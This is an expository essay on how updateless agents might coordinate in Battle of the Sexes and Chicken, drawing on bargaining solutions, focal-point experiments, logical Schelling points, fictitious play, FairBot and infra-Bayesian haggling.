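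They lose less if each follows its own formula. Suppose both see the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Row plays A if the number is below 5/6, and Column plays A if it is below 3/5. They mismatch when the number falls between 3/5 and 5/6, which happens 7/30 of the time, or about 23%. The table shows their average payoffs for each combination of formulas.

| Formula each player follows | Column: Nash | Column: Kalai–Smorodinsky |
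|---|---|---|
| Row: Nash | 3.5, 1.17 | 2.57, 0.93 |
| Row: Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.57, 0.93 | 2.8, 1.4 |

Choosing a formula is another Battle of the Sexes. Both players want to use the same formula, but Row prefers Nash and Column prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky. The stakes are lower than in the original game, since players who use different formulas still match most of the time. If Row uses Kalai–Smorodinsky and Column uses Nash, each asks for less than the other would allow, but they mismatch just as often as when each uses the formula they prefer.

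An updateless agent has to choose its formula using its prior over which formula the other agent will follow. Row should follow Nash unless it thinks Column is more than 80% likely to follow Kalai–Smorodinsky. Column should follow Kalai–Smorodinsky if it thinks Row is more than one-third likely to do so. If each thinks the other is equally likely to follow either formula, Row follows Nash and Column follows Kalai–Smorodinsky.

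Players who agree on the formula can still mismatch if they measure gains from different points. Suppose both use the Nash solution, but Row measures gains from (0, 0) and Column measures them from the mixed equilibrium. Row then sets the probability of A at 5/6 and Column sets it at 19/30, so they mismatch 20% of the time, almost as often as when they used different formulas.

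## Focal points that agents can find by reasoning alone

Players who use different bargaining formulas often fail to coordinate, even when both formulas are reasonable. They would do better if one formula, or one equilibrium, stood out to both of them. A focal point, also called a Schelling point, is an option that players expect each other to pick because it stands out. Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

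In one of Schelling's examples, two army commanders want to stop advancing without a battle but cannot talk to each other. A river may strike both as the obvious place to halt, even if it leaves one army with the better land. The commander with the worse land still halts there, because each expects the other to treat the river as the boundary.

Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, distinguish focal points based on payoffs, such as an equal split, from those based on labels, meaning the names of the players or their options. In Battle of the Sexes, swapping the players along with their options gives back the same game, so a theory that uses only the payoffs cannot favour either coordinated outcome. But if the options are called Heads and Tails, players may both choose Heads because people say "heads" first. If the players are called King and Duke,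 the King's preferred option may seem the natural choice. Standard game theory does not use such names, and Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that the solution depend only on a game's mathematical structure rules them out.

### How conflict weakens a label

Labels work well when the players prefer the same outcomes. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked people to imagine that they and a Chicago student each had to go to either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building. Each would get $100 if they chose the same building and nothing if they didn't. Of 60 people, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two people picked at random would meet 82% of the time. In another version, one player got $101 and the other $100 if they met at one building, and these payoffs were swapped if they met at the other building. Only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower in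 this version. If people in both roles chose it equally often, they would meet 52% of the time.

Crawford and colleagues also had pairs of students play a game for real money, in which each student chose X or Y. The table gives the results as Isoni and colleagues report them.

| Payoffs from a match | Share choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
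| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

With a difference of only ten cents, people matched less often than if each had tossed a private coin, which would give 50%.

The players' incentives had hardly changed. Suppose X is Row's favourite. Column gets $5 if both choose X and $5.10 if both choose Y, so Column should choose X if it is more than about 50.5% confident that Row will, compared with 50% when the payoffs are equal. The unequal payoffs therefore seem to have changed how people thought about the game, and not just their incentives.

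*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* suggests an explanation based on "level-k" thinking. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Suppose level-0 players ignore the labels and choose their own favourite 52% of the time. A level-1 player then expects 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 from giving way. Insisting is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45 if the favourite pays $5.10, but 0.48 × $6 = $2.88 if it pays $6. Level-1 players therefore give way when their favourite pays ten cents more and insist when it pays a dollar more, and two of them mismatch in both cases. The data show a similar switch. When the favourite paid $5.10, the players who stood to gain more from X chose it less often than the others did. When it paid $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose their own favourite.

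Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes led people to follow the label more often when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when the payoffs were unequal.

### Cues that survive some conflict

Labels help players coordinate more when the game looks like a bargain over objects. In a 2013 experiment by Isoni, Sugden and two colleagues, each player had a "base" on a grid that also held two discs worth money. Each player separately claimed discs and kept what they claimed, but if both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games each disc lay near one player's base, which hinted that each player should take the closer one. In others the positions gave no hint. The table shows the share of the available money that players could expect to earn, based on the experiment's figures. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how confident a player would need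 to be that the other would follow the hint before following it themselves, if it assigned them the less valuable disc.

| Values of the discs | With the hint | Without it | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% | 50% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% | 55% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% | 73% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% | 91% |

The improvement was statistically significant for the 6:5 and 8:3 games but not for the 10:1 game. The hint was therefore less useful when the disfavoured player needed more confidence to follow it.

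A later experiment separated the effects of conflict of interest and unequal payoffs. In its "pizza night" game, a couple choose between two pizza restaurants, and the wife enjoys pizza more than the husband does. She therefore gets more than he does wherever they meet, but they don't disagree about where to go. People coordinated better in this game than in Battle of the Sexes, even when one got 17 and the other 4, though not as well as with equal payoffs. Isoni and colleagues conclude that conflict of interest causes most of the loss in coordination.

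Singling out a player may work better than singling out an option. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and others on a Battle of the Sexes that paid 600 points to the player who got their favourite match and 200 to the other. Pairs reached Row's favourite match 19% of the time, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. This rose to 62% when Row chose first, even though Column didn't learn Row's choice, and to 96% when Row could send a non-binding message. Choosing first made Row stand out. Two updateless agents could use the same cue if they agreed on who was first, but agents in a commitment race disagree about that.

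People from different places also respond differently to the same cue. In a 2014 study by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing, players in the United States and India chose among three colours. Two of the colours favoured one player, and the third paid both the same. Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal option, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards the equal one.

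### Why a focal point gives a reason to act

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* argues that salience alone cannot give a player a reason to choose an option. Salience makes a combination of actions conspicuous, but each player still needs a reason to do their own part in it, and appealing to salience again would be circular. The same difficulty arises in Hi-Lo, where both players prefer to match on High. Each should choose High if the other will, but the other is in the same position. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden describes a long disagreement about whether success in such games requires a departure from ordinary individual rationality. Schelling and the philosopher David Hodgson thought that it does, and David Gauthier argued in 1975 that it does not.

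Team reasoning is one such departure. A player asks "What should we do, and what is my part in it?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" In Hi-Lo the answer is clearly High. In Battle of the Sexes, both matches give the pair a total of 3, so the team has no preference between them, and a label could break the tie without lowering that total. In Chicken, the highest total comes from both swerving, which is not an equilibrium. Team reasoning therefore helps most when the players agree to think as a team and something outside the payoffs breaks the remaining ties.

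The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, who developed the theory, disagree about when a player should reason as a team member. Bacharach holds that people find themselves thinking as a team with some probability, and then do what is best for the team, even at some risk to themselves. Sugden requires assurance that the other player is reasoning the same way. In later work, he also requires each player to get more than they could guarantee alone. Both matches in Battle of the Sexes meet this test, since a player can guarantee only 2/3 alone and gets at least 1 from a match. In Chicken, a player can guarantee 1 by swerving, and gets exactly 1 from an equilibrium in which the other goes Straight. Neither pure equilibrium therefore meets the test, but a fair coin toss between them does if it is judged before the toss.

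In virtual bargaining, a related account, players act on an imagined agreement. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) gives a formal version that excludes any agreement where a player's most profitable departure would hurt the other. This excludes mutual swerving in Chicken, because a player who switches to Straight gains 1 and the other loses 2. The players then apply the Nash solution to the remaining agreements, using one of the game's equilibria as the disagreement point. In Battle of the Sexes without a coin, this leaves the two matches tied.

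This formal version of virtual bargaining doesn't use labels, so it can't break the tie the way a focal point might. Misyak and colleagues suggest that later versions might include them. They also note that virtual bargaining, unlike team reasoning, doesn't need the players to share a goal. For example, a servant helping a lazy despot move a table knows that he will be the one to take the longer walk.

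People may settle ties between tacit agreements by watching each other. In *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024), pairs of strangers played 30 rounds of a game in which each could press a button or not. In the first experiment, if only one pressed, that player got 7 points on average and the other got 3. If neither pressed, they got 1 each, and if both did, they got nothing. One player was red and the other blue, and both saw a coloured die rolled before each round. They could tacitly agree to press only when the die showed their own colour, only when it showed the other's colour, or on alternate rounds.

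A model in which players infer the most likely agreement from their partner's past choices predicted 67.0% of decisions in the first experiment. A model in which they repeat whatever has worked before predicted 61.5%. The first model best described only 36 or 24 of the 118 players, depending on the measure of fit, so many people were probably doing something else. According to *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2016), it is well established that people coordinate on focal points, but not how they do it. Both team reasoning and level-k thinking can explain much of the evidence.

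### Logical Schelling points

Two agents with no common culture cannot rely on famous buildings or alphabetical order. They can still ask what the other would find obvious, but the answer has to come from something any reasoner could notice. In one of Schelling's questions, which comes close to this case, respondents had to name the same positive number as everyone else, and two-fifths chose 1. According to Janssen's *Focal Points* (1997), one can reach this answer by asking which selection rule gives an unambiguous result. "The smallest" picks out exactly one positive number, "the largest" picks out none, and "an even one" picks out too many.

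A logical Schelling point is a focal point that agents can identify by reasoning alone, without communication or shared history. The term has no settled use. Some writers use it for an equilibrium, but the same idea could equally apply to a rule for choosing equilibria, a prior or a common algorithm. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* defines a similar idea fairly exactly. Its "cosmic Schelling answer" to a question is the answer that members of all plausible intelligent civilizations would most often give if each replied separately and they all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer.

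The post applies this to moral questions, such as whether lying is bad, and argues that very simple and general answers have an advantage. It also argues that if one answer is slightly more likely than the rest, everyone trying to converge has a reason to choose it, which makes it much more likely.

This effect is weaker when the players prefer different outcomes. If two players only want to match, each should choose any option that the other is more than half likely to choose. In Battle of the Sexes, Column should follow a focal point at A only if it is more than two-thirds confident that Row will. The post also assumes that everyone is trying to give the same answer and that everyone knows this. Two agents playing Chicken may not know this about each other, and either may prefer to insist on going Straight.

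### Ranking the rules

An agent looking for a logical Schelling point could proceed as follows:

1. List the rules that could pick an equilibrium.
2. Rank them by how much they stand out, for instance by simplicity, symmetry or invariance, which means giving the same answer however one describes the game.
3. Predict how the other agent would rank them, given that it is also looking for a common answer.
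4. Play one's part in the equilibrium that the top rule selects.

In the unequal Battle of the Sexes, matching on A gives Row 4 and Column 1, matching on B gives Row 1 and Column 2, and a mismatch gives both players 0. The players again share a random number. Invariance rules out "the option that comes first in the alphabet", since the names of the options are arbitrary. It also rules out the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, because they change with the scale of a player's utilities. Invariance allows a fair coin flip between the two matches, as well as the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions measured from (0, 0).

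| Rule | Probability of A | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3/5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Nash | 5/6 | 3.5 | 1.17 |

The test removes several candidates, but the players rank the rest in opposite orders. The fair coin is perhaps the simplest to state. But if the players could also match on a third option with the same payoffs as A, an even draw among the three matches would give Row its favourite payoffs two-thirds of the time. A player who cares about this will think a more complicated rule stands out more.

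### Where the ranking breaks down

Simplicity depends on the language in which an agent describes the rules. "Maximize the product of the gains" is short in a language built from multiplication and comparison, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is "equal shares" in a language with a single word for a player's share of the most it could gain. Switching between two general programming languages can change the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one into the other. The choice of language therefore matters little when one rule is vastly more complicated than another, but the rules in the table are all short, and the fixed amount may be much larger than the differences between them.

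Experiments on bargaining show a similar dependence on description. In studies by Alvin Roth and colleagues, which Isoni and colleagues review, two people divided 100 points, each of which gave its owner a 1% chance of winning their own prize. The prizes could have different values, but the Nash solution is always 50 points each. Pairs commonly agreed on this split when each player knew only their own prize, but often equalized their expected winnings when both knew both prizes. When the experimenters stated the prizes in chips and kept their cash values private, players tended to equalize expected chips. Equality stood out each time, but what the players equalized depended on how the experimenters presented the game.

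Agents may also rank the rules according to the result they want. Row can look for a criterion that puts the Nash solution first, while Column looks for one that favours the fair coin, and both may be sincere. In a 1992 experiment by Judith Mehta and colleagues, two players could divide £10 if they pooled four aces, but both got nothing if their demands came to more than £10. When one player supplied three aces and the other supplied one, both an equal split and a three-to-one split were natural. Of the players with three aces, 52% demanded £5, 24% demanded £6 and 12% demanded £7.50. Of those with one ace, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50. Most people made a demand they could defend, but a demand for £6 or £7.50 failed whenever the other player demanded £5.

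An agent might also change which option stands out. A reader of *The Prototypical Negotiation Game*, a LessWrong post, said that if strangers would meet at the Empire State Building, someone who wanted the meeting elsewhere could in principle move the building. Similarly, an agent that expects others to look for a common rule could promote a language or a set of axioms in which its preferred rule looks simple.

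If the players disagree about which rule to use, they can look for a focal criterion for ranking rules. But if one criterion selects the Nash solution and another selects Kalai–Smorodinsky, choosing between the criteria has the same payoffs as choosing between the rules. Adding further levels of criteria doesn't reduce the stakes unless the players' interests are less opposed at some level.

A focal point is still possible. With the same payoffs, if both agents assign a 90% prior probability to the other treating the Nash solution as focal, both do best to follow it. DiGiovanni thinks very aggressive demands will not be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept demands that are symmetric in some sense. But there are several symmetric rules, and an agent whose prior is that others will give way may not look for any of them.

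Logical Schelling points seem more promising for choosing how to read a coin, such as whether an even digit of pi favours Row or Column, because neither player minds which convention they use until they know the digit. People's success with the Sears Tower suggests that focal points work best when the players' interests agree in this way. If the players know each other's programs, they could treat the programs as numbers and let an even digit favour the player with the smaller number. They would still have to convert programs to numbers in the same way, and exact copies could not use the method because their numbers would be equal.

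### The Nash solution as a focal point

Treutlein makes a detailed case for the Nash bargaining solution. He shows that agents who cannot communicate must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach a Pareto-optimal compromise, so each needs a way of choosing weights that the others will also find. The Nash solution could provide the weights if it stands out to all of them. Agents that predict each other in detail may in effect be bargaining, so each could reasonably expect the others to use a formula from bargaining theory.

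Treutlein says only that the Nash solution "could be a relevant Schelling point", and has several reservations. One is that the disagreement point is unclear. Another is that, with three or more agents, some may be able to do better by leaving the general compromise and making their own, and Treutlein shows that this is sometimes true of the Nash solution. Each agent would then also have to work out which group the others were trying to join, and it could not learn this from a focal formula. The problem of breakaway groups doesn't arise in Chicken or Battle of the Sexes, which have only two players.

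The most important reservation for two updateless agents is that Treutlein's model assumes a common prior. The players can have different beliefs about each other once they know their own values and circumstances, but these beliefs are all derived from that prior. Treutlein names relaxing this assumption as an important area for future work. Agents with different priors may disagree about what each can expect from an agreement, and so compute different Nash solutions from the same formula.

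### Meeting behind a simple veil of ignorance

The agents might instead look for a focal prior. In one proposal from the LessWrong discussions, agents keep the commitments that their logically earlier selves would have made. This leads to a commitment race, so they also keep the commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew who they were or what they valued. Behind the veil, they would have wanted to avoid destructive races.

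But an agent that has set aside its identity, values and place in the world also needs a way to choose its prior. Demski objected that each agent might be behind its own veil. The proposal's answer is a "Schelling prior", which should be easy for many kinds of agents to reason about and clearly not chosen to favour anyone. A commitment helps only if others find it credible, so each agent has some reason to choose a prior that others can recognize.

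Soto replied that the agents still have to choose the same veil. Suppose most minds would regard five priors as natural. Each prior leads to a different outcome if everyone adopts it, and the third might be slightly better for Row than the others. Row could then commit early to the third prior, hoping that Column will go along, which would restart the race to commit first. Soto thought such commitments somewhat less likely than ordinary ones, but saw no general argument against them.

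Soto also objected that aggressive commitments may look good even behind the simplest veil. Suppose an agent in Chicken doesn't know whether it will be Row or Column, gives each a probability of 1/2, and is choosing a policy for Row. Let c be the probability that Column Swerves. If Row goes Straight, the agent expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 when Column Swerves and 0 when it doesn't, or 2.5c overall. If Row Swerves, the agent expects 3 when Column Swerves and 2.5 when it goes Straight, or 2.5 + 0.5c overall. Row should therefore always Swerve. But if going Straight while Column Swerves were worth 10 to Row instead of 4, the agent would expect 5.5c from going Straight, and Row should do so whenever c is above 1/2. An agent behind the veil would then choose a commitment that could lead to a crash almost half the time.

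The proposal's defender asked why this would be a problem, since the result seems optimal if powerful agents gain more than weak ones lose. Soto answered that it is optimal only if one adds up everyone's preferences at face value. Some agents might have utilities that grow exponentially with the number of paperclips they get, and maximizing such a sum could require everyone else to give them everything. Soto, who cares about happy people, would not consider that a good outcome. An agent that foresees it has a reason to refuse to go behind the veil, or to insist on a different scale for the utilities.

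Even so, Soto thought a simple veil might prevent most commitment races in practice, but had intuitions for and against this. Whether it does would depend on which agents actually exist and which priors they find natural, as well as on the structure of their games.

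## Learning about each other and lowering demands step by step

A focal prior would have to coordinate two agents before either knew anything about the other. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that reaching an equilibrium takes learning. In most accounts, players learn by playing the game many times and adapting to the results. They can play these rounds for real or work through them in their heads, which is called fictitious play. Demski knows of methods that need no learning but finds them artificial.

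### Imagined rounds

In fictitious play, each player counts the other's past actions and chooses the best reply to their frequencies. Each player's count starts with some made-up observations, which act as a prior. In Battle of the Sexes, Row plays A if Column's share of A is above 1/3, and Column plays A if Row's share of A is above 2/3.

The players' starting beliefs determine which equilibrium they reach, and whether they reach one. Suppose each starts with even odds on the other playing A or B, and gives this belief the weight of three observations. Row plays its favourite, A, twice while Column plays its favourite, B. Row now puts Column's share of A at 30% and switches to B, but Column puts Row's share of A at 70% and switches to A. They mismatch again, return to their favourites, and keep repeating this pattern without ever matching. Their frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium,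 but each gets 0 instead of the 2/3 it would expect there. If Column had started out 75% confident that Row would play A, both would have played A in every round. If instead Row had been 75% confident that Column would play B, and Column had kept its even odds, they would have settled on B.

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) explains how imagined rounds could arise for a single game. An agent predicts what will happen by looking at similar problems that are small enough to work out, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These smaller games come earlier in logical time, and the agent can treat them as previous rounds. It could then play tit-for-tat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating if the other player cooperated in the imagined round before.

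Once the players respond to earlier rounds, each also has a reason to influence what the other learns. If Row goes Straight in every imagined round of Chicken, a Column player using fictitious play soon expects Row to go Straight more than half the time and Swerves from then on. Demski adopts Yoav Shoham and colleagues' point that learning is hard to separate from teaching. They also found it odd to learn how to play a game once by playing it repeatedly, since sensible players would take advantage of the repetition.

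A commenter suggested that players could learn from past rounds without being able to condition their moves on them. Demski replied that the learning method could then have the same effect as such conditioning. It might learn to go Straight by testing whether this teaches the other player to Swerve. Repeating the whole repeated game doesn't help either, because the result is a longer repeated game. Another commenter asked when agents would have a reason to imagine compatible series of rounds. If Row's imagined series ends with both playing A and Column's ends with both playing B, they mismatch in the real game.

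### The folk theorem

Repetition makes many more outcomes stable. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about future rounds, almost any average payoffs that they can jointly produce can result from an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold them down to. In Battle of the Sexes, a player can always secure 2/3. All of these plans can therefore be equilibria:

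| Plan | Row's average payoff | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 1 |
| A in two rounds out of three, otherwise B | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Take turns | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always B | 1 | 2 |
| Take turns, but mismatch in every other round | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The players can enforce any of these plans by switching permanently to the mixed equilibrium if either player departs from it. Even the last plan is stable among very patient players, because someone who spoils a planned mismatch gains at most 2 once and then loses 1/12 on average in every later round.

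In Chicken, repetition also makes it an equilibrium for both players to always Swerve, which is not an equilibrium in a single round. A player who goes Straight gains 1 in that round, but then gets 1 instead of 3 in each later round if the other responds by going Straight from then on. But repetition also allows equilibria in which each player averages barely more than 1 per round.

Demski says that repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where the remaining task is to avoid the bad equilibria. Avoiding them would be progress in a game where both players agree on which equilibria are bad. In Battle of the Sexes, it would rule out the last plan in the table, but Row and Column rank the other four in opposite orders.

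### FairBot as Grim Trigger

Some agents seem to cooperate by logic, without learning. FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Their cooperation is one of the best models of what Demski calls a "handshake" between updateless agents.

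Demski points out that the usual way to calculate what such agents do looks like a repeated game. The calculation runs in stages, and at each stage a statement counts as proved if it has held at every earlier stage. There is nothing before the first stage, so FairBot counts its opponent's cooperation as proved and cooperates. At later stages it cooperates only if the opponent has cooperated at every earlier stage, which is the strategy known as Grim Trigger. Demski concludes that "UDT can't dance with its eyes closed", but offers the comparison as an analogy and not as a proof.

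The same calculation produces a mismatch in Battle of the Sexes. Suppose each player gives way if it can prove that the other will insist on its own favourite outcome, and otherwise insists. At the first stage everything counts as proved, so both give way. From the second stage on, neither has insisted at every earlier stage, so neither's insistence counts as proved and both insist. FairBot succeeds in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because its designer has already decided which outcome it should hold out for.

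### Learning for an agent that doesn't update

All this fits poorly with updatelessness. A player who learns how the other behaves and then chooses based on the new beliefs is updating, which an updateless agent declines to do.

Demski suggests staying updateless about observations while learning logical facts. Soto criticized this compromise because other agents might not follow it. An agent that does follow it could learn from imagined rounds, since they are calculations.

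*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives another reason to allow some learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many possible worlds, but a broad prior includes strange hypotheses. Suppose an agent starts out 50% confident that it lives in a world of lizards who richly reward agents for updateful policies. If it finds itself on Earth, it will still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, for the sake of rewards in a world it knows it isn't in. Similarly, a hypothesis about distant beings who reward going Straight could make an agent crash no matter how much it learned about the other driver.

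Demski therefore considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At each moment, the agent follows the policy that is best by the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier time, and that time keeps advancing without limit. Demski doesn't fully endorse the condition, which belongs to a family of proposals called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*. These proposals let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating. One commenter objected that an agent cannot tell in general which updates are safe, and that each update gives up some strategic advantage. Demski answered that an agent facing many similar decisions could be updateless in some of them and learn in others.

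Eventual Learning leaves open how far an agent's beliefs should lag behind what it knows. In Chicken, an agent with a longer lag takes account of the other's stubbornness later, so it goes Straight for longer and the other may give way first.

### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a kind of learning in which the pace of concessions determines what each player gets. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel for agents whose environment may lie outside the range of possibilities they can consider (AXRP, 2021). Another agent of similar complexity is one such environment. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one aspect of the other player's behaviour and leave the rest open. For example, Row might suppose that Column will play A whenever Row played A in the previous round, and assume nothing about other rounds. Row values the hypothesis by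 the payoff Row could guarantee if it were true.

Kosoy described the proposal in the comments on Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a later write-up by a researcher working from Kosoy's draft, sets out the procedure for a repeated game:

1. List the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Keep those that promise the highest payoff.
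3. Pick one of these at random, weighted by the prior.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then start again.

Each agent therefore starts by demanding the best payoff in the game and lowers its demand when it can't get that much. Agents stop lowering their demands when they form a coalition that can guarantee what each member demands. With two players, the coalition may be both of them or just one.

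In Battle of the Sexes, Row begins by hoping that Column will always play A, and Column by hoping that Row will always play B. Each demands 2, but their payoffs can total at most 3. They mismatch, drop these hypotheses and try slightly less ambitious ones, such as matching on their own favourite nine times out of ten and on the other's favourite the tenth time, which is worth 1.9. If they lower their demands at the same speed, they stop at 1.5 each and divide the rounds equally between A and B. If Column lowers its demand three times as fast as Row, they stop when Row demands 1.75 and Column 1.25, and they play A in three rounds out of four.

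The table shows the players' average payoffs after they stop, assuming that demands fall steadily and that the players settle as soon as both demands can be met.

| Speed of Column's concessions | Battle of the Sexes: Row, Column | Chicken: Row, Column |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Row's | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |
| Three times Row's | 1.75, 1.25 | 3.4, 2.2 |
| Nine times Row's | 1.9, 1.1 | 3.73, 1.55 |

Equally fast players in Chicken end up always swerving, because this gives each of them 3. If mutual swerving gave them less than the average from flipping a coin to decide who goes Straight, they would take turns going Straight, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds.

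How quickly an agent lowers its demands depends on its prior, because it has to rule out every hypothesis that predicts a high payoff before it tries one that predicts a lower payoff. If Row's prior contains three times as many high-payoff hypotheses as Column's, Row will take roughly three times as long to lower its demands. Kosoy adds that the speed may also depend on how much an agent discounts the future.

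### Choosing how fast to give way

Slow agents do better against fast ones, so each player would like to be the slow one. Suppose Row and Column play 30 rounds of Battle of the Sexes and get nothing until they settle. A hard bargainer lowers its demand by 1/24 each round, and a soft one by 1/8. Two soft bargainers settle after 4 rounds, a hard and a soft one after 6, and two hard ones after 12. Their average payoffs over all 30 rounds are:

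| Bargaining style | Column: soft | Column: hard |
|---|---|---|
| Row: soft | 1.3, 1.3 | 1, 1.4 |
| Row: hard | 1.4, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 |

This is Chicken, with hard bargaining as Straight. Kosoy makes the same comparison for agents that slowly learn which learning method to use. With these speeds, the comparison to Chicken holds for games lasting between 18 and 42 rounds. In a longer game, the delay matters less and hard bargaining is better whatever the other player does, so both players would be tempted to bargain even harder.

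Kosoy expects that if two identical agents haggle over their bargaining styles, both will become soft. If one agent is harder at this earlier stage, it is more likely to be the hard bargainer in the game itself. The players' priors therefore also influence how they choose their speeds.

### What is proved and what is not

Kosoy first announced that infra-Bayesian agents converge to Pareto-optimal outcomes, but withdrew this as a general claim in the same discussion, explaining that some of the thinking behind it had been confused. Kosoy's revised claim is that two players reach such an outcome if they take about the same time to lower their demands from their best payoff to the one they can guarantee alone. If their speeds differ greatly, one may end up playing safe while the other plays the best reply to that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both then defect. With three or more players, even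 identical agents can end up with an inefficient outcome.

The correction does less damage in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes. Playing safe in Chicken means always swerving, and the best reply is to go Straight, so the players reach a pure equilibrium in which the cautious player gets 1. In Battle of the Sexes, the fast player might even benefit. In the write-up's example, a player plays safe by going to their favourite pub no matter what, and the other player learns to go there too. With the payoffs used here, neither A nor B guarantees anything by itself, so a player that has given up hope of cooperation and doesn't randomize might as well insist on its favourite, exactly as a stubborn player would.

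*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves a guarantee for a single agent. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true and its prior gives that hypothesis some weight, the agent's average payoff will be at least what the hypothesis allows it to guarantee, in the limit where it cares about the distant future as much as the present. A second proof extends this to an infinite class of hypotheses by letting the agent consider more of them as it becomes more patient. Both proofs use a simplified model in which hypotheses state which moves are possible but not how probable they are. The agent must also be able to return to its starting position whatever it has tried. This excludes opponents that play Grim Trigger, the strategy Demski found in FairBot, because they would punish one failed experiment in every later round.

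The write-up only conjectures what happens when two such agents meet. Besides making compatible demands, the players have to start the same pattern at the same time. If Row begins a cycle of A, B, A, B one round after Column, they never match. The write-up proposes filling the priors with "password" hypotheses, under which the other player will join a given pattern once the agent has made a particular series of moves. With enough passwords of different lengths, both agents should eventually finish one at the same moment. But they may use up many of their passwords while their demands are still too high. Kosoy, who guided the write-up, later commented that the argument was informal, without even a rigorous conjecture, and that "the jury is still very much out".

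Stronger results exist when the designer chooses the target in advance. In *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020), Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues give both players an algorithm that aims for the egalitarian bargaining solution of a repeated game. They prove that, with high probability, each player's total shortfall after T rounds grows at about T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The players can learn to reach this target, but they must first agree on it and on a common scale for their utilities. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) makes the related criticism that research on learning agents usually studies games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept.

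Haggling also needs many rounds, and two updateless agents may meet only once. Kosoy hopes to extend the idea to single games between agents that can read each other's programs, where the haggling would take place in logical time. It may also be possible to show that any agent that learns well enough on its own will haggle when it meets another. That result would give Demski the "naturalistic" account of games he wanted, with no special reasoning about other players.

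### Whether the prior can be arbitrary

Even if all the conjectures are true, the outcome depends on the priors. Wei Dai told Kosoy that the proposal also needed a way to choose an agent's prior, and that an answer like "it's subjective/arbitrary" would be unsatisfying. Dai was generally wary of approaches that look close to a solution, because new problems tend to turn up. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly said that part of the work of philosophy is to determine what our priors should contain and whether they are purely subjective.

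Kosoy replied that the prior is clearly subjective. Agents with a particular prior are likely to do well in universes that are typical of that prior, and no prior is best in all universes. This extends the argument about playing Chicken against a rock. A prior that makes an agent slow to concede does well against agents that concede quickly and badly against those that also concede slowly, and the game doesn't determine which kind an agent will meet.

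Kosoy does think there are limits on which priors are reasonable. Two priors count as equivalent if the probabilities they give each hypothesis are always within some fixed factor of each other. Kosoy expects one class of equivalent priors to be right, but no prior within it to be uniquely right. This may be enough for a lone learner, since a fixed factor often makes little difference in the long run. In haggling, though, it can permanently change the result. If it makes Column concede three times as fast as Row, Column gets 1.25 instead of 1.5 in every round after they settle.

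Kosoy's reply seems right as an answer to anyone who wants a prior that wins everywhere. But Dai asked how an agent should choose a prior, and if two agents each picked a reasonable one from the right class, one agent's prior could still be slower than the other's.

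## Limiting the loss when the agents' choices conflict

Two agents with reasonable priors may still both go Straight. Several proposals are meant to make such conflicts rarer or less harmful without first settling which equilibrium is right.

### Giving way part of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) starts from a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they always defect. Suppose one player demands that the other cooperate in all four rounds, and will cooperate in only three in return. The player who accepts would get 9 and the player who made the demand would get 14. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should refuse, even though 9 is more than the 8 from mutual defection, because anyone who could read the code of an agent that accepts such deals would never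 offer it a better one.

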